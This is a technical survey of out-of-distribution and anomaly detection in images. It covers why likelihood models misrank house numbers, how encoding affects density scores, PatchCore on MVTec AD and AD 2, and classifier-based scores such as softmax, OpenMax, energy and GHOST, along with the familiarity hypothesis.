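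A one-dimensional example shows why this matters. If a model has correctly learned a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its average log density on data with mean 0 and variance v is −½ log 2π − v/2. That is −1.42 on its own training distribution and −1.04 on data with variance ¼. For the constant-stretch Glow, a second-order approximation gives the house numbers a higher likelihood whatever the trained weights. The researchers call the approximation crude, and it doesn't cover the ordinary Glow, but it implies that reducing the contrast of images should raise their likelihood, and they found that it did for both datasets.

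### Proposed remedies

Serrà and colleagues (2019) blamed input complexity. A plain image takes few bits to describe under almost any model, so they subtracted the length L(x) of the losslessly compressed image file from the number of bits the model needs to encode the image, −log₂ p(x). Glow encodes the average photograph in about 10,640 bits and the average house number in 7,340. If the compressed files were 11,000 and 6,500 bits long, the scores would be −360 and 840, and the house number's higher score would rank it as less familiar.

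Ren and colleagues (2019) used a likelihood ratio for a similar purpose. They trained a second model on images corrupted with noise, so that it would learn mostly background statistics, and scored each image by the ratio of its likelihood under the main model to its likelihood under the second.

A typicality test also flags images that are *too* likely. In a standard normal distribution with D dimensions, the density peaks at the centre, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √D from it, or 55 for D = 3,072. The test accepts a batch of N images if their average log density is within ε of the expected value:

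|H + (1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ)| ≤ ε

H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over the familiar distribution. Flat-coloured images fail this test because their likelihood is far too high. A single image is harder to judge than a batch because familiar images vary widely in likelihood, and averaging over a batch evens out that variation.

Geometric accounts distinguish density from probability, which is density multiplied by volume. A density of 1,000 over a region with a volume of one millionth gives a probability of 0.001. Kamkari and colleagues (2024) argued that a model can therefore assign a high density to images of house numbers and still almost never generate one. They proposed estimating the number of directions in which an image can vary while remaining likely under the model, and flagging images with high likelihood but few such directions.

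Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) instead blamed errors in the models. If photographs and images of house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of photographs would assign zero density to every image of a house number.

### Why a perfect density is not enough

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue against blaming model error. They doubt that the two kinds of image are completely separate, since even the slightest Gaussian noise would make both densities positive everywhere. Their main argument also applies to a model whose density estimate is exact.

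They begin with a principle: given unlimited data, a detector's verdict should not depend on how someone encoded the input. A faulty part is faulty whether its photograph is a bitmap or an equivalent file in another format. Density breaks this principle. If f is an invertible re-encoding, the density of the re-encoded data is

p_f(X)(f(x)) = p_X(x) · |∂f/∂x|⁻¹

so density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. Suppose a brightness value x between 0 and 1 has density 2x, which makes dark values rare. Someone might store x² or x⁴ instead, and either can be converted back to x without loss.

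| Brightness x | Density when storing x | When storing x² | When storing x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

The dark value ranks as the most anomalous in the first encoding and the most normal in the third, while no value stands out in the second. Le Lan and Dinh prove general versions of these results under mild conditions. An invertible map can make the data uniform in any number of dimensions, which also defeats the typicality test. Another can give every point any desired positive density s. It keeps all coordinates except the last, which it replaces with the integral of p/s along that coordinate. In two or more dimensions, an invertible map can even swap a normal point with an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Mapping data to a standard normal distribution, as Glow does, therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

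They also construct an image for which the ordinary pixel encoding is misleading. Nearly all its pixels are shades of black, spread over a cube of colour values with a volume of 1,000. About one pixel in 1,000 is white and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, and each of these two colours occupies a cube of volume 1. Black and white have the same density, about 0.001, while the grey has a density of 0.0001. A perfect density model therefore flags the grey pixels, which look almost black, but not the white ones.

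Le Lan and Dinh largely accept that nobody stores photographs in an encoding meant to fool a detector, but point out that camera settings, image processing and downsampling also transform images, and that people choose them for reasons unrelated to detection. It is better to deliberately choose a representation in which the differences that matter are large. That choice supplies the assumption about anomalies that the density lacks. The scale of each feature matters as well as its meaning, because stretching a meaningful axis can reorder densities just as stretching brightness did.

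Le Lan and Dinh also recommend dividing the density by an explicit background density. Re-encoding the data multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. With a background uniform in x, the ratio in the table's example is 2x in all three encodings. Ordinary density scoring amounts to assuming a uniform background in whatever encoding the data uses. The compressor and the noise-trained model serve as two other backgrounds, and the rare-pattern theory in the previous section also uses an explicit reference distribution. Each of these backgrounds is a guess about what anomalies look like, and the detector performs poorly if the guess is wrong.

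### PatchCore and industrial inspection

In factories, a chosen representation has worked very well. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, introduced PatchCore, which learns from photographs of defect-free parts and trains no network of its own:

1. Pass each photograph through a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday images.
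2. Read the activations of two middle blocks at each of 784 positions, and average each position with its immediate neighbours. This gives one vector per patch of the image.
3. Put the vectors from all the photographs into a memory bank. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) puts the total at some 200,000 for a typical set of 200 to 300 images.
4. Thin the bank by repeatedly keeping the vector farthest from those already kept, until between 1% and 25% remain.

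PatchCore measures the distance from each patch in a photograph of a new part to the nearest stored patch. It bases the image's score on the largest of these distances, and raises the score if the stored patch in that pair is itself unusual. The same distances, laid over the photograph, map the suspected defect. The method is essentially the nearest-neighbour detector used on tables, applied to better features.

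Roth and colleagues chose the middle blocks because the last layers lose fine detail and are tuned to ImageNet's categories. Detail matters, as using only every third position in each direction lowered AUROC to 96.8%. Keeping only 1% of the bank lowered AUROC from 99.1% to 99.0% and cut the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds.

They obtained these figures on MVTec AD, a dataset from the machine-vision company MVTec with fifteen categories of objects and textures, such as carpet and leather. With a quarter of the bank, PatchCore misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test images, at a threshold chosen to give the best result on those same images. The best combination of networks reached an AUROC of 99.6%. For locating defects pixel by pixel, PatchCore's AUROC was 98.1%, compared with 87% for an older autoencoder.

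Reconstruction can still work well. For the object categories of MVTec AD, *Noise & pattern* (2025) lists image AUROCs of 88.8% for a VAE and 99.2% for PatchCore, and reports 99.9% for its own autoencoder. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports 98.7% on the whole dataset with only eight normal images per category. The three highest scores are too close to show much about which method is better.

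Like nearest-neighbour detectors for tabular data, PatchCore needs training data free of defects, which MVTec AD provides. Thinning the memory bank could make contamination more harmful, because the thinning tends to keep vectors far from the rest, and these would often include patches from a scratched part.

Some defects don't show in any single patch. MVTec's LOCO dataset separates structural anomalies, such as dents, from logical ones, such as a permitted object in the wrong place. PatchCore compares each patch with its whole bank of stored patches, regardless of the patch's position in the image, so a correct component in the wrong place may match a stored patch almost perfectly.

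### Harder tests in 2025 and 2026

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading methods on older datasets often differed by less than one percentage point. The new dataset has eight new scenarios and more than 8,000 images, with transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and normal parts that vary widely. Some test images have different lighting from the training images. MVTec keeps the correct answers for part of the test data on its own server so nobody can tune a method to them.

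The leading methods at the time averaged below 60% on AU-PRO. This measures the share of each defect's pixels that a detector marks, averaged over defects so that small ones count as much as large ones, and summarised over thresholds with few false alarms. *SuperAD* (2025) reports an average of 53.8% for PatchCore.

A public challenge in 2025 used the hidden images and a stricter measure. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked pixels that are defective) and recall (the share of defective pixels that are marked). These are some of the results, in per cent:

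| Method | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| MSFlow, the best older method under regular lighting | 21.8 | 9.0 |
| SuperAD | 47.75 | 43.19 |
| ISVL, the winner | 53.81 | 51.43 |

PatchCore's 99.1% is an AUROC and its 3.7% is an F1 score, so the gap between them doesn't measure how far its performance fell. Suppose a defect covers 100 pixels in an image of a million, and a detector marks all of them along with 5,000 sound ones. It wrongly marks only 0.5% of the sound pixels, so its AUROC is at least 99.5%, but its precision is about 2% and its F1 is under 4%. F1 also depends on the choice of threshold, unlike AUROC. The low AU-PRO figures are better evidence that the new images are hard, because they don't depend on a single threshold.

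SuperAD is the most informative entry on representation. Like PatchCore, which inspired it, SuperAD uses a memory bank and needs no training, but it takes its features from DINOv2, a newer and much stronger pretrained network, and fills the bank with deliberately varied normal images. Some of its advantage may come from how it sets its threshold. The other four valid entries, including the winner, built on INP-Former, which reconstructs features from a few prototypes of normal appearance. Several entrants also altered their training images to imitate other lighting, and the winner lost 4% of its score under mixed lighting, compared with 59% for MSFlow.

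Lighting remains a weakness in 2026. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compared versions of that model with one and six prototypes on the public part of MVTec AD 2, training each version once. Underexposure lowered both versions' scores for detecting and locating defects, while overexposure made little difference. Under another lighting change, the six-prototype version detected defects almost as well as before, losing only 1.7 points of image AUROC, but was much worse at locating them, losing 9.3 points of AU-PRO.

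## Using a classifier to recognise unknown classes

PatchCore and the generative models learn what normal images look like without using class labels. Often, though, someone has already trained a classifier on labelled images and wants to know which new images belong to none of its classes. Dietterich's lecture slides, *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describe a project of his that assessed the health of streams by photographing the insects in them. The classifier recognised 54 classes of interest to the US Environmental Protection Agency with about 90% accuracy, but the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and the nets also bring up leaves, small rocks and trash. In 2011 the project's simple detector for unknown classes had an equal error rate of about 20%, meaning that at one threshold it missed about a fifth of the images from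 unknown classes and wrongly rejected about a fifth of those from known classes. Dietterich considered the classifier unusable until someone solved this problem.

### Why softmax always picks a known class

A classifier with K classes turns its feature vector into K logits, ℓ₁ to ℓ_K. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

The softmax probabilities sum to one, so for K classes the largest is always at least 1/K. An unknown animal seldom produces the even spread of probabilities that would indicate that none of the classes fits. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the fast-growing exponential function in softmax. In a classifier with three classes, a logit 2 higher than both others gives a probability of 0.79, and a lead of 5 gives 0.99.

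Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trace the complaint back to Matan and colleagues, who noted that softmax can give a class a high probability when its logit is barely active. Their early remedy added a constant to the denominator:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / (exp(α) + Σ_j exp(ℓ_j))

The constant works like an extra class, "none of the above", whose logit is always α. Setting α = 5 lowers the top probability for the logits (2, 0, 0) from 0.79 to 0.05, but for (10, 8, 8) only from 0.79 to 0.78. A designer can also train a real extra class on a collection of unwanted images. Dhamija and colleagues call the classes in such a collection "known unknowns" and the classes that nobody thought to include "unknown unknowns".

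### Open space risk and OpenMax

Researchers in computer vision gave the problem a formal description in 2012, when Scheirer and colleagues defined open space risk, the risk of labelling inputs that lie far from all the training data. They expressed it as a ratio:

R = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns x to a known class and 0 where it rejects x. O is the open space far from the training data, and S is a large region containing both O and the training data. Suppose the training foxes have values between 5 and 15 on a single feature, and S extends to 105. A classifier that labels everything above 5 as "fox" covers 100 units of S, of which 90 are open space, so R = 0.9. If it labelled only values between 5 and 20 as "fox", R would fall to 5/15, or 0.33.

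The definition leaves open which space to use and how to measure distance in it. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, chose the space of logits. Softmax does badly there, because raising one logit always raises that class's probability, however far the logits move from any that occurred in training. Their replacement for softmax, OpenMax, works as follows:

1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
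2. Measure the distance of each of these images from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances.
3. For a new image, take the ten classes with the highest logits. For each, measure the distance d from the class average and compute W = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ), the probability that the image is an outlier for that class. The fit in step 2 supplies τ, λ and κ.
4. Multiply the logit of the class ranked i by 1 − W(10 − i)/10. The top class can lose up to 90% of its logit, and the tenth loses nothing.
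5. Add up everything removed to form the logit of an extra class, "unknown", and apply softmax to all K + 1 logits.
6. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

The Weibull distribution comes from extreme-value theory, which shows that under broad conditions the largest values in a sample follow one of a few standard distributions, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. OpenMax can therefore model the edge of a class without modelling its centre.

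Suppose a classifier of foxes, badgers and deer gives a raccoon dog the logits (10, 4, 2). Softmax calls it a fox with a probability of 0.997. If W is 0.8 for all three classes, the logits shrink to 2.8, 1.44 and 0.88, "unknown" receives the remaining 10.88, and its probability exceeds 0.999. For a real fox with the same logits and W = 0.1, "unknown" receives only 1.36, and the probability of "fox" stays at 0.994. (The algorithm as Bendale and Boult printed it has the exponential term in place of W, which would shrink the logits of images *near* the average. Their text and Dietterich's summary both make clear that distant images should lose the most.)

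Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They mixed 50,000 images of known classes with 15,000 from 360 unknown classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, artificial patterns that the network labels with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than the best threshold on softmax probability, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It did especially well on the fooling images, which made up half of the images to be rejected, so the gain on real unknown classes is harder to judge. When they lengthened the tail in step 2 beyond 20 distances, OpenMax rejected more unknown images but also too many known ones.

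Bendale and Boult prove that a threshold on OpenMax's "unknown" probability limits open space risk, but only in the space of logits. The network can still map an unfamiliar animal to logits close to those of a known one. They acknowledge that OpenMax will probably accept an unknown species of shark if the known classes include similar sharks.

### Softmax probability, maximum logit and energy

In machine learning, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed maximum softmax probability in a 2016 paper, which Salehi and colleagues credit with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". The method runs the classifier as usual and flags an image if its largest softmax probability is low. The anomaly score is 1 − max p_k, where p_k is the softmax probability of class k.

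Hendrycks and Gimpel found that this probability is a poor measure of confidence but useful for ranking inputs. Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave photographs of scenes an average top probability of 72%, although they fitted none of its classes. Familiar images usually scored higher, and the AUROC was 95%. The method did less well when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. With fifteen newsgroup topics known and five held out, the AUROC was 75%. For a model trained to tag parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was only 61% when the unfamiliar text came from weblogs.

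The same score also separates correct from incorrect predictions on known classes, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10. This helps a user who wants to catch both misclassifications and unknown classes. But the biologist can't tell from a low probability whether she has a raccoon dog or a blurred fox. For this reason, Bendale and Boult described thresholding as rejecting uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes.

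Softmax discards information that the logits contain:

| Logits | Top softmax probability | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 | 2 | 2.24 |
| (10, 8, 8) | 0.79 | 10 | 10.24 |
| (10, 10, 0) | 0.50 | 10 | 10.69 |

The first two rows have the same softmax probabilities because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and adding 8 to every logit leaves those differences unchanged. If the features of a fox, such as ears and a bushy tail, raise the logits, the second image contains much more evidence of a known animal than the first, but the softmax probabilities don't reflect this.

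The maximum logit keeps it, with −max ℓ_k as the anomaly score. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommends this score as the baseline for classifiers with many classes, where similar classes share the probability. The third row could come from a clear photograph of a fox, given to a classifier that has two fox species. Softmax probability would rank that photograph as less familiar than the input in the first row, where the evidence is weak.

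Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits:

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k / T)

T is a temperature, normally 1, in which case the energy is the negative of the last column. Higher energy means a less familiar input. They also derive the relation

log max p_k = E(x) + max ℓ_k

For the first row this is −2.24 + 2 = −0.24, and for the second −10.24 + 10 = −0.24. The overall level of the logits appears in both terms with opposite signs, so it cancels. In one real example, their classifier gave a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six unfamiliar datasets, using energy reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 51% to 33%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%.

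Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar images. However, the usual training loss depends only on differences between logits, so minimising it doesn't guarantee that familiar images have higher logits overall. Energy and maximum logit usually behave alike, because the log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K, where K is the number of classes. This limit is 3.0 for 20 classes and 6.9 for 1,000.

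More recent methods change how the score uses the logits. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, add some of the other high logits to the maximum, choosing for each network which ranks to add. On ImageNet they report an FPR95 6.73% lower than with the maximum logit alone. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for classes whose logits tend to be high whatever the image shows, by subtracting each class's average logit on familiar data before computing the energy. It then combines the result with two further checks, one near the decision boundary and one on transformed copies of the image.

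### Distances between feature vectors

A network may compute more than a thousand features, and each logit is only one weighted sum of them. Two methods instead measure how familiar an input is directly from its feature vector h. They apply the distance-based detectors used on tabular data to the features the network learned for separating the known classes.

Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis method (2018) assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape:

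1. Compute the mean feature vector μ_k of each class.
2. Subtract from every training vector the mean of its class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the results.
3. Score a new image by its distance to the nearest class, min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much familiar images vary along it. If one feature has a variance of 1 within a class and another, uncorrelated feature has a variance of 100, a deviation of 5 scores 25 in the first and only 0.25 in the second, although the ordinary distance is the same. Dietterich lists an AUROC of 93.9% for this simple version and 89.9% for softmax probability, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data. Lee and colleagues' full method improved on the simple version.

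*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the Gaussian assumption, which real features may not satisfy. The method divides each training feature vector by its length and stores the result. It does the same to a new image's feature vector, then scores the image by the distance to the k-th nearest stored vector. This requires much more storage than the Mahalanobis method, which keeps only the class means and a covariance matrix. For ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, with 1,280 features each, the nearest-neighbour method needs about 6.7 gigabytes at four bytes per number, compared with about 12 megabytes for the Mahalanobis method.

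### GHOST and differences between classes

GHOST (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) combines the two lines of work by dividing the maximum logit by a measure of how far the image lies from its predicted class. The team, which includes OpenMax co-developer Boult, criticises OpenMax's extreme-value step. A fit to the 20 most distant images depends heavily on any mislabelled ones among them, and the user must choose the tail length and the distance measure.

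GHOST instead records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature for every class, again from correctly classified training images. For a new image with predicted class k, it computes

s = Σ_d |h_d − μ_{k,d}| / σ_{k,d}

and then ℓ_k / s, with low values indicating an unknown class. If the features are Gaussian, a familiar image deviates by about 0.8 standard deviations per feature, so with 1,280 features s is about 1,020. A raccoon dog that deviates twice as much needs twice the logit of a fox to look equally familiar.

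Rabinowitz and colleagues also measured how much performance varied between known classes, which overall scores hide. They set each method's threshold so that it accepted 10% of the unknown images, then calculated the share of each known class's images that the system both accepted and labelled correctly. They divided the standard deviation of these shares by their mean. If the mean were 60%, for example, a value of 0.5 would imply a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. For a large transformer trained on ImageNet and tested on unknown images from a public photograph collection, the value was 0.38 for softmax probability, 0.52 for maximum logit, 0.82 for energy and 0.17 for GHOST.

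A single threshold can therefore work well for foxes and discard most of the badgers. The network's accuracy already varies between classes. As thresholds became stricter, the other methods widened this gap, while GHOST kept it nearly constant over most of the range. In the same test, GHOST had the highest AUROC, 0.95, compared with 0.87 for softmax probability and 0.82 for maximum logit. It did poorly on DenseNet-121, an older network in which about 8% of the feature distributions failed a test of normality, compared with about 3% in the two main networks. Rabinowitz and colleagues advise users to run the normality test on their own network before using GHOST.

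### Activation shaping and pooling

Another family of methods, called activation shaping, changes the feature vector before the network computes its logits, and then usually applies the energy score. The best-known example, ReAct (2021), replaces each feature h_d with min(h_d, c), where c is a constant. This cap limits the abnormally high activations that unfamiliar images can produce in some features.

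Suppose the "fox" logit is the sum of three features. A fox has features (2, 2, 2) and a logit of 6, while an unknown object has (1, 1, 9) and a logit of 11. Capping each feature at 2 leaves the fox's logit at 6 but lowers the unknown object's to 4. Related methods remove weak activations (ASH) or weak connections (DICE), or multiply the whole feature vector by a factor that depends on the image (SCALE), all without retraining the network.

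Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, compared these methods on ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the plain energy score also accepted 57% of unfamiliar ones, while ReAct accepted 31% and SCALE 22%.

Their method, Catalyst, uses information from one step earlier. Many networks compute each feature at every position of a grid laid over the image, then average over the positions, a step known as pooling. On a 7 by 7 grid, a feature with a value of 9.8 at one position and 0 elsewhere has the same average, 0.2, as a feature with a value of 0.2 everywhere. Catalyst takes the maximum, mean or standard deviation of each feature before pooling, caps these values, adds them up and multiplies an existing score by the total. Combined with ReAct, it reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted to 17%. The gain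 over SCALE was marginal when the unfamiliar images closely resembled the familiar ones, as with CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10.

The same researchers' other method, described in *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), puts this information into the feature vector itself. It either replaces each average with the maximum or adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average, then passes the new vector to any of the existing scores. With the nearest-neighbour score on Swin-B, a transformer, adding the standard deviation raised the average AUROC from 87.0% to 91.6%, while using the maximum lowered it to 85.5%.

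Some kinds of activation shaping failed badly on that network. DICE had an average AUROC of 35.3%, SCALE 28.5% and ASH 16.5%, so all three usually rated unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones. ReAct still worked, with 85.5% against 81.8% for plain softmax probability. A detector that works on a ResNet therefore may not work on a transformer.

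## What classifier-based scores respond to

Softmax probability, maximum logit and energy can all come from a network trained without images of raccoon dogs, so it isn't obvious why they should help to recognise one. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that an unknown object gets a low maximum logit mainly because it lacks familiar features, and hardly at all because it has new ones.

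### The familiarity hypothesis

Suppose the "fox" logit is the sum of three features, which detect pointed ears, a bushy tail and red fur. A fox activates them at (4, 4, 4) and gets a logit of 12. A raccoon dog has the tail but not the ears or the colour, so it might activate them at (0, 4, 1) and get a logit of 5. Its dark face mask, which a naturalist would notice first, doesn't affect the score if the network never learned a feature for it.

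Several groups had already found that images of unknown classes produce shorter feature vectors. Vaze and colleagues observed this in a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and Tack and colleagues observed it in a network trained without labels. Dietterich and Guyer repeated the six-class split and counted how many features exceeded an activation of 1. Images of known classes had about 10 such features on average, and images of the other four classes had about 6.

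These counts don't show whether the missing activation is related to the object. To find out, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a dataset that includes the outline of each object. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, birds and trains, and held out seven, including cats, cars and sofas. They blurred the object in a copy of each image and left the background sharp. If a feature's activation changes between the two versions, the feature must depend at least partly on the object.

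They sorted the features into four types by whether blurring lowered or raised their activation and whether their weight was positive or negative. If the hypothesis is right, an unknown object should lower the maximum logit mostly through positive-weight features that blurring weakens. In the image with the lowest maximum logit, these features lowered it by 6.2 compared with the average familiar image. Negative-weight features that blurring strengthens lowered it by another 1.1, and the other two types together lowered it by less than 0.2. Across all 857 unknown images, the positive-weight features that blurring weakens accounted for virtually all the variation in the score. Some unknown images activated these features more than the average familiar image did, and the detector rated those images as the most familiar.

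The classifier in this experiment was a weak detector, with an AUROC of only 67%. Dietterich and Guyer therefore also tested three predictions. The first was that the maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance. A logit weights the features separately for each class, while the Mahalanobis method applies one set of weights to all classes and includes features that are irrelevant to the class in question. They obtained these AUROCs, in per cent:

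| Test | Maximum logit | Softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 unknown classes | 88.3 | 87.8 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 known and 10 unknown | 75.7 | 72.6 | 54.0 |
| ImageNette, 6 known and 4 unknown | 81.4 | 78.4 | 45.4 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 easier unknown classes | 81.8 | 78.5 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 harder unknown classes | 73.2 | 71.8 | 51.5 |

The result agrees with the prediction but is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the Mahalanobis method would also do badly if its Gaussian assumption were wrong. By contrast, the method scored well on house numbers, which come from a different dataset.

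The second prediction was that hiding part of a known object would cause false alarms. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects and left the unknown ones sharp, AUROC fell from 67% to 54%. The third prediction was that training on additional labelled classes would improve detection, because it produces more informative features. They added 80 CIFAR-100 classes to the 10 known ones during training and ignored the extra logits when scoring. This raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%.

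The hypothesis implies two kinds of error for the wildlife cameras. If a fox and a raccoon dog appear in the same photograph, the fox activates all the usual features and the detector misses the raccoon dog. A fox half hidden by a bush may raise a false alarm. For the first problem, Dietterich and Guyer recommend locating each object and scoring it separately. This depends on an object detector that can find animals that were not in its training data.

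### When the features cannot tell

A network may also fail to learn the features that would distinguish an unknown class. Garrepalli (2022) argues this from information theory in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*. Naming one of k classes takes at most log₂ k bits, rounded up, which is 5 bits for 20 animal species. Training for classification therefore does not require the network to retain any other information about the animal.

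In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) build on this problem to argue more broadly that feature-based and logit-based scores don't measure what the user wants to know, which is whether an input comes from a different distribution. Distances between feature vectors measure how unusual the network's representation of the input is, and scores based on logits measure how uncertain the network is about which known label to choose. Li and colleagues argue that better formulas can't fix this.

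In their simplest demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a network to classify the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs, whose feature vectors overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Separating cats from vehicles doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. They report no other score for this test, and the table above shows that the Mahalanobis method can be close to chance where the maximum logit does well. However, the logits are computed from the same features, so they couldn't separate cats from dogs either if the overlap were complete.

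To measure the problem in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate the feature vectors of familiar and unfamiliar images using labels that no real detector has. They used its AUROC on new images as a proxy for the best that any feature-based method could achieve, and called the remainder irreducible error. Garrepalli had earlier proposed the same kind of oracle to distinguish faults in the features from faults in the score.

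A linear oracle isn't strictly an upper bound. Suppose a single feature is −1 for foxes, 1 for badgers and 0 for raccoon dogs. No single threshold separates the raccoon dogs from the rest, but the distance to the nearest class mean separates them perfectly. With hundreds of features, a linear classifier has many more ways to separate the classes, so the oracle is probably a reasonable estimate of the information in the features.

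Li and colleagues tested four ImageNet networks and found that the oracle could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images on the harder datasets. Using much larger networks reduced the error, but the improvement with size was slow. The error was still above 5% with the largest network, a DINOv2 model pretrained on internet-scale data.

A second source of error was irrelevant features. Li and colleagues reduced the feature vectors to between 32 and 256 principal components, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis method its highest AUROC on the unfamiliar images being tested. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the two transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the components that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on two others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar images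 will look like.

Scores based on logits can also fail because a network's predictions can be uncertain for a familiar image and confident for an unfamiliar one. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, which makes the network's predictions uncertain even though the photographs are familiar. The scores separated these photographs from unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. On images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, the scores did no better than chance.

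Combining several networks doesn't remove this problem. Researchers often train an ensemble, several networks with different random starting weights, and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. With more training data, the networks that fit the data become more alike and disagree less, even though there are just as many kinds of unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues illustrated this with a Bayesian final layer trained to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, which got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they added training data.

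A one-dimensional example shows why a detector needs information about the unfamiliar inputs. Familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and unfamiliar values follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below 0 fits the familiar data badly, but it ranks larger values as less familiar. Its AUROC approaches 92.1%, the highest possible in this example.

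### How far the criticism reaches

These results refute the claim that a classifier trained only on known classes can reliably detect any unfamiliar input. They are weaker evidence against using the scores for a particular task, because the irreducible error is specific to one network and one set of unfamiliar images. If DINOv2's error on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of similar-looking unknown classes, is a little over 5%, its features contain most of the information needed to detect them. The three-class network is close to a worst case, because its training did not reward learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Training a wildlife classifier to separate foxes from badgers and deer does more to reward learning about ears, tails and fur.

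One of their examples may not be a failure. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A score threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 95% of those from another collection, SNLI. SNLI uses the same three labels, so accepting its examples is sensible if the model labels them correctly.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, and that an extra "anything else" class can work if its training examples represent the inputs the system will encounter. They would prefer methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. These methods would also need an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like, by Bayes' rule. The biologist can choose her assumption by holding out some of the species in her data and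 measuring how well the classifier detects them as unfamiliar. She can use the result to judge how well it might detect similar animals, but it is of very little use for judging whether it would detect a camera fault.

### Classification accuracy and closely related species

If detection depends on the classifier's features, a better classifier should also be a better detector. Vaze and colleagues argued in 2021 that much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition came from the stronger networks and training recipes used with newer methods. They found that a well-trained ordinary classifier, scored by its maximum logit, matched the specialised methods.

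Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, tested the idea on amateur naturalists' photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist. They trained networks on 745 bird species and sorted the unknown species by their distance from the known birds in the taxonomic tree. A species one step away shares a genus with a known bird, a species four steps away is still a bird, and plants are seven steps away. They also ran experiments with 1,501 known insect species.

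Unknown species from a known genus were the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. Lang and colleagues call this the "familiarity trap". A close relative of a known bird activates the same features and gets a confident wrong label, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts. Detection improved with taxonomic distance from the known species, except that plants and fungi were harder to detect than the animals one step closer. Lang and colleagues suggest this is because many of the network's training photographs had plants in the background.

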